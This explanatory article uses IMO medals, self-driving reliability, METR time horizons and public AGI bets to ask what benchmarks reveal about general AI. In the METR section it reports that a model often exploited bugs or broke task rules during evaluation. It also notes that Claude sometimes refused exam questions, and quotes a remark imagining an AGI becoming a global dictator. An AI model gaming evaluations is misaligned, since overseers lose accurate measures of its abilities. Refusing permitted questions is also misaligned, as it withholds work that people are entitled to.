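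Christiano's doubts were mainly about the hardest problems. He put the chance of bronze or silver at around 20% and said that neither would surprise him. He separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. Yudkowsky gave no probability for that. The hardest problem was normally defined as problem 6. It was problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, because software can sometimes solve geometry and algebra problems without much insight.

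Christiano also wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his mind. His probability of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%. His probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI becomes vastly more powerful very quickly, would rise from 30% to perhaps 50%. If gold came in only some of the years and without the hardest problem, both probabilities would rise by less. The post gives no such figures for Yudkowsky, who stood to gain or lose only credibility as a forecaster.

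They measured that credibility in bits. The bet's score is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two forecasters gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave the outcome twice the probability the other did gains one bit.

- If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn log2(0.16 / 0.08) = log2(2) = 1 bit.
- If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn log2(0.92 / 0.84) = log2(1.095), or about 0.13 bits.

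The payoffs are unequal because both men thought gold was unlikely. If no AI won, Christiano would have given that outcome only slightly more probability than Yudkowsky did, so he would deserve only a little credit. By his own probabilities, each man could still expect to gain from the bet. Christiano's expected gain was 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bits, and Yudkowsky's was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits.

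After the results of July 2025, a public prediction market on the question resolved as "yes", and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. Christiano's other prediction was correct, because no AI solved the hardest problem in time. In 2024 Google's system solved problem 6, which almost no student managed. But problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so the exception in Christiano's definition made problem 3 the hardest, and the system failed it.

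Christiano first suggested that, given this one bit of evidence, anyone who had trusted the two equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. A commenter objected that this was far too strong, since neither man had spent long thinking about the IMO, and proposed a factor of about 1.05. Christiano agreed that doubling was unreasonable as advice. The commenter seems right, because Yudkowsky had himself given the event about a one-in-six chance. He was less surprised than Christiano but hadn't predicted it.

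### Silver, gold and perfect scores

Google DeepMind's 2024 entry combined two specialised programs, AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and that the computation took two to three days. The programs solved four of the six problems, failing on both combinatorics problems, and scored 28 points, which met the silver-medal standard.

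A year later Google entered a version of Gemini, its general language model. It worked from the official problem statements, wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and finished within the contest's time limit. It got full marks on the first five problems and failed the sixth, for 35 points, exactly the cutoff for gold. IMO coordinators, who mark the students' work, graded the proofs by the same criteria but did not examine the model. Google had given the model extra training on proofs and some general tips on approaching the IMO. It had also supplied a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, the kind of material students study beforehand but can't take into the exam.

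OpenAI got the same score on the same five problems. According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, its experimental language model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet. OpenAI had three former medallists, rather than the IMO's coordinators, mark each proof. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes the work as a two-month sprint by three people.

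The grading in 2025 was less orderly than the word "official" suggests. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes AI company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to mark proofs on the spot. Coordinators normally work from confidential marking schemes and discuss scores with each other to keep them consistent. But Google and OpenAI both published their proofs, so anyone who doubted the grades could check them.

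Neither company had released its winning model at the time. Publicly available models scored below 40% on the same problems, according to *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new competitions before the problems can get into their training data.

By July 2026 that gap had closed. AFP reported in The Standard that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, each announced a perfect score of 42. Companies got the problems only after the students had sat the exam and had to submit their solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu says the rules barred human intervention and the solutions went to the IMO's organisers for grading. Seven of the 666 students also scored 42.

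In its own test, Anthropic had Claude Opus 5 solve each problem four times without tools. Three AI models judged all 24 proofs correct. Human experts then marked one proof per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each seven out of seven. This is better evidence of reliability than any of the 2025 results, because a model that only sometimes finds a correct proof would probably have failed at least once in 24 attempts.

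| Year | System | Score | Time | Translation and help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Two to three days | Experts translated the problems into formal languages |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | 4.5 hours per session | No translation; sample solutions and general tips |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | 4.5 hours per session | No translation, tools or internet |
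| 2026 | Huawei's and Xiaohongshu's models | 42 | A set limit, after the students' exam | No human intervention |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 42 | A cap on the length of its output | No tools |

Gold has also become cheap. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), by the coding-tool company Cline, reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model anyone can download, scored 30 points on the 2026 problems, one above the gold cutoff. Cline let each model make several attempts and kept the best score on each problem, which no student can do, and used other AI models to mark the answers. Because the margin was only one point, a single attempt marked by human judges might well have earned silver. Scores also vary between testers. Cline gave 35 points to the Chinese model Kimi K3, while an investor who tested it on the same problems reported 42.

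### Did the 2025 medal teach us anything?

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), published less than a month after the medals, argues that they showed very little new about what AI could do because of bad luck with the problems. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems on a scale from 5 (easy) to 50 ("brutal"). He rated the six 2025 problems, in order, 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50.

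Most years have two easy problems, two medium and two hard. The 2025 contest had five rated 25 or lower and one that reached 50. Only one other year since 2000 had five problems rated that low, and only two other problems in that time reached 50. AI had already solved harder problems than the five it solved in 2025. AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before, and Gemini Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from the American national contest in spring 2025. Solving the five easier problems and missing the sixth therefore showed almost nothing new about AI's ability.

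Epoch also looked for signs of creativity in the proofs and found few. The problem rated 25 can be solved by trying the obvious approach, substituting prime numbers into the condition and seeing what follows. The easiest problem, which involves covering a triangle of dots with straight lines, was the most revealing. A person can notice that, in any triangle above a certain size, one of the lines must run along a side. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, so you can keep shrinking the triangle until the problem is trivial. Chen's solution makes this step in a sentence, while the AI systems took paragraphs of algebra, apparently because they couldn't picture the triangle.

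The sixth problem asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that will cover a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 squares while leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and column. The natural guess, 4,048, is far too high. No language model found the right number. The programmer Simon Willison notes that only 6 of the 630 students solved the problem and only 55 others got any points.

Christiano lost the bet in much the way he had thought he would if he lost. In the discussion under his post, a former silver medallist who had helped to choose problems for a similar contest went through the 2015 paper. The five easiest problems that year were of kinds that specialised software might be able to solve, so a machine could score 35 without coming close to solving the sixth. Christiano replied that 2015 was the sort of year in which an AI might win gold. With four contests to try, he thought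 one paper was fairly likely to be easy, and most of his 8% estimate came from that possibility.

The one real advance Epoch credited to the 2025 systems was in reliability. Each had only one submission per problem, and neither left a logical gap in its five proofs, even though no software could check proofs written in prose. Reliability matters more as proofs get longer. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 5-step proof without error about 95% of the time, but a 100-step proof only about 37% of the time.

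Epoch's own forecasts are a useful check on its argument. Before the contest, it gave a 70% chance that a specialised system like AlphaProof would win gold, but only a 5% chance that a language model would either produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or problem 6. Language models then solved problem 3, which met the literal terms of the 5% forecast. Epoch can fairly answer that problem 3 is normally hard and this one wasn't. But that means it had judged difficulty by a problem's position on the paper, which was misleading this time. Even so, general language models had become good at proofs sooner than Epoch expected, and Epoch gives this too little weight in its later article.

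The 2026 paper was a better test. It was harder for the students, with a gold cutoff six points lower and a median score of two points or fewer on four of the six problems. Even the American team, which came second, lost 15 of the 42 available points on problem 3, according to IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026). AI systems got everything right. But the last problem was probably easier than the one they had failed to solve in 2025, since four of the six Americans solved it, so the perfect scores alone don't prove that AI could solve a "brutal" problem by July 2026.

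The research results of 2026 leave much less doubt. In May, an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known question in geometry (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September, and released 706 significant results at once in October. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that Claude took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. In August, Claude proved a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, but Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude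 had proved the hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs the next day. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

This doesn't really refute Epoch, which argued that the medal was weak evidence, compatible with fast progress as well as slow. Epoch said that failing the sixth problem ruled out only extremely rapid progress. But anyone who read "we didn't learn much" as "not much is happening" was badly wrong within a year. Epoch cared most about whether AI can be creative in mathematics, which is also harder to settle than one might expect. In 2024, AlphaProof solved its hardest problem with a long, tedious case-by-case argument unlike any of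 the seven solutions in the official guide. Mathematicians hoped that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would bring new ideas, but Williams reports that this one is still too long and too rough for anyone to say whether it does.

### Did anyone call it AGI?

There seems to be no well-known case of someone defining AGI as an IMO gold medal and then announcing in July 2025 that AGI had arrived. Few people had committed to that definition. The contributor who coined "IMO AGI" wasn't recommending it as a definition. The Grand Challenge ranked the IMO among the "ultimate grand challenges" for AI, which is a claim about difficulty. Christiano treated gold as evidence that would move one of his forecasts by 15 percentage points. Luong and Lockhart, announcing Google's medal, still wrote of being on the path to AGI. People who say AGI is already here generally cite a much wider range of abilities.

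Some of this is probably moving the goalposts, since a feat often looks less impressive once a machine has managed it. But there were good reasons to doubt the test before any AI passed it. Epoch's 70% estimate was for a medal won by a program that could do only mathematics. A forecaster who thought such a result likely could not also treat a gold medal as sufficient for AGI.

Surprisingly, general language models won the medals in 2025. That is better evidence of generality than the score itself, but neither the Grand Challenge nor the bet required it. A forecaster who wanted to use the IMO as evidence about AGI could have required a system that its developers hadn't built for mathematics. OpenAI's model would have had a good claim to pass, but people would have disputed whether Google's did because of its extra training and tips.

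The same dispute has since moved to a harder problem. After the Riemann announcement, Yudkowsky wrote that this was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Hardly anyone expected it so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A panel of forecasters with strong track records had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the seven Millennium problems, which include Riemann's, by the end of the year.

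Williams takes Yudkowsky's reading seriously but also describes a world in which AI can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggles to plan a wedding. This is more plausible than it sounds, because mathematics suits current training methods unusually well. If a system without general intelligence could help prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the proof, like the gold medal, would be only modest evidence of AGI.

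## Why did AI master Olympiad problems before driving in all conditions?

Most adults can learn to drive and hardly any could win an Olympiad medal, yet AI mastered Olympiad problems before driving in all conditions. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests and draughts, but engineers struggled to give them the perception and movement skills of a one-year-old. People now call this general pattern Moravec's paradox.

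Moravec's explanation was that animals' ability to see and move has evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so the brain does a huge amount of work that we never notice. Abstract reasoning is much newer, and it feels hard partly because people aren't very good at it. How hard a task feels to us is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine.

The pattern still holds in 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested people and AI models on questions meant to be easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. People did worst on mathematical and algorithmic questions (76% correct) and best on vision (84%). The order was reversed for 18 AI models, which scored 98% on mathematical and algorithmic questions and 83% on vision. Only the order of the categories can be compared, not the scores, because people answered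 a larger set of questions than the models and the researchers had kept only questions that some model got wrong.

Moravec's explanation is plausible, but a forecaster can't tell from it when machines will catch up. The technical differences between mathematics and driving are more useful for that.

### Why mathematics is easier to practise

A computer can check proofs written in Lean, so developers can use them to train a model by reinforcement learning. The model tries a problem many times, the checker picks out the attempts that worked, and training makes similar attempts more likely. Nobody has to read the attempts, so a model can practise on millions of problems. Automatic checking is only part of the explanation, since the language models that won gold in 2025 wrote their proofs in prose.

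Driving has no such checker. A crash is an obvious failure, but a safe arrival doesn't prove that the car made good decisions, because it may have been lucky. Companies have to pay people to ride in test cars or label recordings, which is much slower than running a checker.

A model working on a mathematics problem can also discard a thousand bad proofs and submit the one that works, using only some extra computing time. A self-driving car can't undo a mistake on the road and try again.

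An Olympiad problem also arrives as a few lines of text that contain everything the solver needs. A car first has to work out what is in front of it. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues analysed. Often the model had misjudged a position or miscounted objects that partly hid each other. Extra reasoning didn't help much with these mistakes. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but only 3 points on vision. Waymo's cars have lidar (laser sensors that measure distance) and software built for driving, so they may not share a chatbot's trouble with photographs. But the result suggests that the long reasoning behind recent progress in mathematics won't fix perception by itself.

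Driving leaves little time for long reasoning. IMO contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem, and the problem doesn't change while they think. A car on a freeway at 65 miles an hour covers about 95 feet every second, and the drivers around it react to what it does. The car can't always stop to give its software more time, because a stopped car may block an ambulance.

Driving software can practise easily in simulation, but this practice is less reliable than practice in mathematics because a simulator has to approximate how a cyclist behaves or how tyres grip slush, whereas a chess program practises with the exact rules of chess. Software that does well in the simulator may have learned to exploit errors in the approximation. Companies therefore still need millions of miles on real roads, and even those miles contain very few of the events that matter most for safety.

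### 275 million miles without a death

The United States has about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, or one every 92 million miles. A car driving nonstop at 30 miles an hour would take roughly 350 years to cover that distance. A company therefore needs a very large fleet to show that its cars are no more deadly than human drivers.

Suppose a fleet has a true rate of *r* deaths per mile and drives *m* miles. If deaths occur independently, the chance of seeing none is e^(−*rm*). To show with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, *m* has to be large enough that a fleet exactly as deadly as they are would have only a 5% chance of getting that far without a death:

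e^(−*rm*) = 0.05, so *m* = ln 20 / *r* = 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock published this calculation in 2016. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover the distance. At its current rate, Waymo would cover it in about two years in California alone, so this kind of proof is now realistic for a large company.

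The result is still weak, because a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, even if the fleet were just as safe as before. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 66 years at Waymo's current pace in California. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, so a fair comparison for a city taxi needs a different rate. After each major software update, the old miles may no longer count.

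The IMO requires far less evidence than driving does. In 2025, solving five of the six problems was enough for gold. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others. Its chance of solving at least five, and so winning gold, is 0.8⁶ + 6 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2, or about 66%. A taxi with the same failure rate, one trip in five, would quickly be taken off the road.

### Reliability is a threshold too

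This difference applies to any task, not just driving. A test can require a system to succeed at least once, usually or practically always, and AI may pass these versions years apart.

Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. Each group contains one original question and three close variants, for example with different names or a different picture. To meet the strictest standard for a group, a model must answer all four questions correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. The top five models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, but on average they met the strictest standard in only 86% of the groups.

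Small gaps on a single try also became large ones on the strict score. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by less than 7 points on a single try but by 29 on the strict score, partly because Claude sometimes refused to answer. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model missed every time, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

This doesn't show that people are more reliable. Human testers answered 91% of the original questions in the final exam correctly, below the top models' single-try scores, and Kelly and colleagues never asked them to repeat a question or try its variants. The exam shows that a forecaster who requires consistency could be waiting for an AI that another forecaster thinks already exists.

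METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports results at more than one level of reliability. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times human experts on software tasks, runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve relating task length to success. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which the expected success rate is 80%.

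An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data. Metavert puts the doubling time at about 129 days. If both horizons keep growing at that rate, the 80% horizon will reach 17.4 hours about ten and a half months after the 50% horizon did. The choice of threshold can also change which model is ahead. Claude Opus 4.6 had a longer horizon than Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50% reliability (12.0 hours to 6.4) but a shorter one at 80% (70 minutes to 90), although the margins of error overlap.

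METR gives no 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Extending the Mythos curve to 99% would give a horizon of only three or four minutes. That estimate is uncertain, because Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI systems have about as much trouble with 2-minute tasks as with 30-minute ones. Still, a software agent that can often do two days' work may be far less reliable than we expect a driver to be.

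Newer models are harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited bugs or broke the rules of the tasks. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if this cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considers neither figure robust. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

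### If AI can't drive, can it do science?

Some sceptics use driving to argue that AGI must be far away. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, but AI still can't drive everywhere after millions of miles of practice and billions of dollars of investment. The sceptics infer that AI lacks the ability to learn from a few examples and cope with new situations. They say science, journalism and management need more of this ability than a routine task like driving does, so AI can't be close to doing those jobs.

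The argument wrongly assumes that tasks fall on a single scale of difficulty, with driving low and science near the top. It looked stronger in 2025, when a sceptic could still say that language models mostly helped mathematicians search the literature. Since then, AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the latter in the same month that Waymo's cars drove into a construction closure. AI can therefore do at least one kind of very hard intellectual work without having mastered driving.

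Defenders of driving as a benchmark can reply that mathematics is a special case, because a computer can check the result. An experiment in biology may take months, and a manager may never find out whether a decision was a mistake. Most jobs, like driving, lack such a quick and reliable check, so driving may be a better guide to them than mathematics.

Some evidence supports this reply. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

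The reply supports the narrower claim that work without an automatic checker may take AI longer. Driving is still an imperfect guide to such work. Scoring a philosophical argument requires neither cameras nor fast reactions, so AI may find it difficult for different reasons than it does driving in snow. AI can also compensate for learning slowly by being fast and cheap to run. For example, it could read every published clinical trial, which no doctor has time to do.

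A sceptic can deny that current AI is AGI without relying on the claim about science. If a definition of AGI requires ordinary driving, an AI that can't drive in winter doesn't meet it. But we can't infer from that failure how soon AI will be able to cure a disease.

### Permits, costs and lawsuits

Some of the delay in driving comes from regulation and legal risk rather than limits in AI's ability. Waymo, for example, waited a long time for permits in California, and a bad crash can injure people and lead to lawsuits. An AI can attempt Olympiad proofs without a permit or any risk of injuring someone.

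Cost can also limit where and when robotaxis operate. A small town may never have enough passengers to cover the cost of cars, maps and remote staff. Even with a perfect driving system, a company might leave part of the Friday-night rush to human drivers, because the extra robotaxis would sit idle for most of the week.

A company with unlimited money, every permit and protection from lawsuits would face only technical limits. It would probably start serving many small towns, but its cars would still drive into construction zones, as Waymo's did on roads where it had permission to operate. It is less clear whether its cars could handle snow and ice, because Waymo's limit on driving in those conditions could reflect caution about liability as well as a lack of ability.

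A forecaster can avoid much of this confusion by asking how far a car drives before a human supervisor has to correct it. Ordinary drivers can use supervised systems in places that no robotaxi company serves, so the answer depends much less on permits and profits.

### A bet on dishes, driving and mathematics

A public bet from April 2022 included a driving milestone of this kind. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 against people who thought extremely dangerous AI might be only three to seven years away. They bet at even odds that no more than one of seven listed milestones would happen by the start of 2026. In a second version, which ran to the start of 2030, the other side had to stake three times as much. One person took each version.

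| Milestone | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Unclear: average scores passed 80% long ago, but the bet requires it in all 57 subjects |
| A training run that uses over 10³⁰ operations or would cost $1 billion at cloud prices | Probably met on cost, but companies rarely publish the figures |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | Met in 2024 |
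| Over 80% on the competition-level programming problems in APPS, counting only the first answer | Unclear: no well-known result, though AI has since reached gold-medal standard at a top programming contest |
| IMO gold, with no open-source requirement | Met in July 2025 |
| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed, with errors in under 1% of tests | No known demonstration meets the criteria |
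| Tesla's Full Self-Driving makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Not shown |

Results on MATH and the IMO were enough to decide both versions of the bet against Barnett and Besiroglu. Barnett had already conceded in March 2023, and Besiroglu that December.

The Tesla milestone was stricter than it looks because it counted mistakes that a human supervisor corrected, and the miles had to include all the weather and roads in which people normally drive. A major mistake included anything that would have stopped the car from reaching its destination. Tesla has not published figures that meet these terms. Waymo was not part of the bet, but if every stop for remote assistance counted as a major mistake, its cars in California would make nearly 500 major mistakes per 100,000 miles.

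Barnett later thought most of the milestones had been badly chosen. After downloading the MATH problems, Barnett estimated that about 80% were simple "plug-and-chug" exercises, although people had described the set as very difficult. Barnett also came to see the driving milestone as too easy, since most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives. Of the seven milestones, only the dishwashing robot still seemed to Barnett a sound choice. Four years after the bet, driving is a sound choice too.

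In the discussion, one of the two bettors wrote that they would be "genuinely baffled" if AGI could be imminent while good self-driving cars and dishwashing robots still didn't exist. A reader answered that an AGI might become dictator of every country on Earth without being able to wash a dish. In 2022, the writer whose post had provoked the bet made the good prediction that AI would master mathematics much sooner than driving or handling objects, which require excellent models of the physical world and "seem unrelated to symbolic intelligence".

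The bet's physical milestones required much greater reliability than its desk-work milestones. MATH allowed one wrong answer in ten, while the robot had to keep errors to fewer than one test in a hundred. The bet therefore can't show whether AI was slower at the physical tasks because they are physical or because they allow so few mistakes.

### Can one system do both?

No publicly known system both proves theorems at Olympiad level and drives a car on public roads, but the systems that do each may be related. In 2024 Waymo researchers built EMMA, an experimental driving model, from Gemini, the family of language models that reached gold-medal standard a year later. EMMA receives camera images and written directions and produces the car's planned path as coordinates in ordinary text. The researchers acknowledged that it could process only a few images at a time, did not use lidar or radar,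 and needed a lot of computing power. LINGO-2, which the British company Wayve tested on public roads the same year, drives and explains its decisions in words.

These projects show that a language model can be a starting point for a driving system, but not that one model can both drive and solve Olympiad problems. Developers train the model further for each task, and it may lose some of its mathematical ability as it learns to drive. A forecaster testing for a unified system could require the same trained model to sit the exam and drive the car, with no further training in between.

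A looser rule would let a language model use a separate program to drive, just as it can use a calculator for arithmetic. But a chatbot could then pass the driving test by booking a Waymo, which requires no ability to drive.

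## Can a set of tests measure generality?

Engineers can often build a specialised system to pass a single test. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, AlphaProof wrote Olympiad proofs and Waymo's cars carry passengers around Los Angeles, but none of them could do the others' tasks. An obvious way to test for generality is to require one system to pass several unrelated tests.

This can make a pass much stronger evidence. In the earlier example, passing one exam raised the chance that a new system was an AGI from 10% to only 25%. Suppose the system has to pass four exams, each of which 90% of AGIs and 30% of lesser systems would pass. Suppose also that, among AGIs and among lesser systems, results on one exam don't help to predict results on the others. Out of 10,000 systems, about 656 AGIs (1,000 × 0.9⁴) and 73 lesser systems (9,000 × 0.3⁴) would pass all four. Passing all four would therefore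 raise the chance that the system was an AGI to 90%.

In practice the gain is smaller, because a model that has read most of the internet may pass four written exams for the same reason. A longer list also produces more false negatives. In this example, about a third of the AGIs would fail at least one exam.

### Metaculus's two lists

Metaculus has two well-known questions asking forecasters when somebody will publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI and the first "general" AI. Each question requires a single system to pass four tests.

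| Question | What the system must do | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Reliably pass a Turing test hard enough to earn the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Disputed |
| Weakly general AI | Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Very likely met |
| Weakly general AI | Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Score met; training data hard to check |
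| Weakly general AI | Learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen, with standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | No known demonstration by a general system |
| General AI | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes text, images and audio | No known demonstration |
| General AI | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from human-readable instructions, using suitable robot hardware | No known demonstration |
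| General AI | Score at least 75% in every subject of MMLU and 90% on average | Average met; companies rarely publish every subject |
| General AI | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in APPS, counting only the first answer | Unclear: no well-known result |

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous word that a reader can resolve only by knowing something about the world. In "The vase didn't fit in the box because it was too small", "it" has to be the box. No program ever won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* explains that silver required the AI to convince judges that the human was the machine.

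In February 2026 the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick argued that AI had passed every part of the weaker list except the Atari game, according to gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI*. Mollick credited GPT-3 with passing the Winograd test, which is generous because GPT-3 scored only about 78% on Winogrande, a large and deliberately difficult set of Winograd-style sentences. Later models have almost certainly scored above 90%. On SAT mathematics, GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in 2023, well above the roughly 600 the question requires. But companies rarely disclose their training data, so an outsider can't check whether a model was trained on fewer than ten SAT exams.

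Specialised programs mastered Montezuma's Revenge years ago. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat a human benchmark on it and 56 other Atari games, but only after practising on billions of frames, while a hundred hours of play is about 22 million. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, published on a personal website, argues that AI satisfied the question "in spirit" in 2020 and that it remains open because one unified system has to learn the game within a hundred hours. It also reports that Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a computer by looking at the screen, struggled with spatial relationships.

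Forecasters didn't think Montezuma's Revenge was far out of reach: the median date on Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), which requires AI to learn the game in under 30 minutes, was at one point February 2026. No company has much to gain from teaching its best model a game from 1984, so we can't tell how much of the delay comes from limits in AI's ability and how much from lack of interest.

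The Turing test may still be a second obstacle. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that it was the hardest test on the weaker list because it was the only one in which people actively try to make the AI fail. Metaculus's administrators interpret the rule as requiring reasonably well-informed judges. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges who chatted with a person and with GPT-4.5 for five minutes chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. The judges were students and paid online participants, so the result doesn't clearly meet Metaculus's standard.

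### What counts as one system

Both questions require a "unified" system, so a developer can't simply combine four specialised programs to qualify. For example, a unified system for the weaker question could explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe its progress while playing the game.

This rule has a loophole. A developer could take an ordinary language model and train it further on SAT problems, Winograd sentences and Montezuma's Revenge. The resulting single network could talk about all three tasks, so it would probably count as unified. But it wouldn't be any more general than the original model, and it might be worse at everything else.

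The stronger question can resolve through a demonstration, a credible statement from the developers, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. Some forecasters expect it to produce a false positive too. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a small play-money market, traders at one point gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would not be comfortable calling the winning system AGI.

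### A two-hour interrogation

Matthew Barnett, who wrote the stronger question, later decided it was out of date and wrote another that relies on a single, much more demanding Turing test. The judges talk with the AI and the human participants for at least two hours. Every judge and human participant must have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails. The judges try to identify the AI, while the human participants try to prove that they are human.

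The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. With five human participants, it passes if at least half of the judges pick one of them, rather than the AI, as the most likely impostor. This is more lenient than it sounds. If the judges couldn't tell the AI from a person, about one in six would pick it by chance. Under Barnett's rule, the AI still passes if half of them pick it.

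The test is broad because the judges can ask about anything, so developers can't train for a fixed list of questions. One judge could teach the AI an invented card game and quiz it on the rules an hour later, while another could ask about a photograph. But the AI also has to hide whatever it does better than people. It would give itself away by answering instantly, or by knowing Hungarian grammar, contract law and organic chemistry equally well. A failure therefore wouldn't show that the AI lacks general intelligence.

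### Ten tasks and a $20,000 bet

On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage bet on a longer list of tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage needs to be about 91% (20 ÷ 22) confident for the bet to be worth taking.

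| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write engaging obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert |
| The best people in the field | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; translate published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |

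The bet avoids some of the problems with Metaculus's lists. A panel of judges decides whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so AI doesn't fail a task just because nobody tried it. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count, but developers may tailor a system to a task to some extent, since a person would also watch some films before writing a screenplay. The bet's list leaves out robotics.

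An AI can fail only two of the ten tasks, and three of them require work of Pulitzer, Oscar or Nobel calibre, so it would have to succeed at one of those three even if it did the other seven perfectly. A reader pointed out that this goes well beyond what most people mean by AGI, since hardly anybody could win any of these prizes. An AI that matched a typical adult at everything would lose the bet. Passing would be strong evidence of generality, as both men agree, but failing would be much weaker evidence against it.

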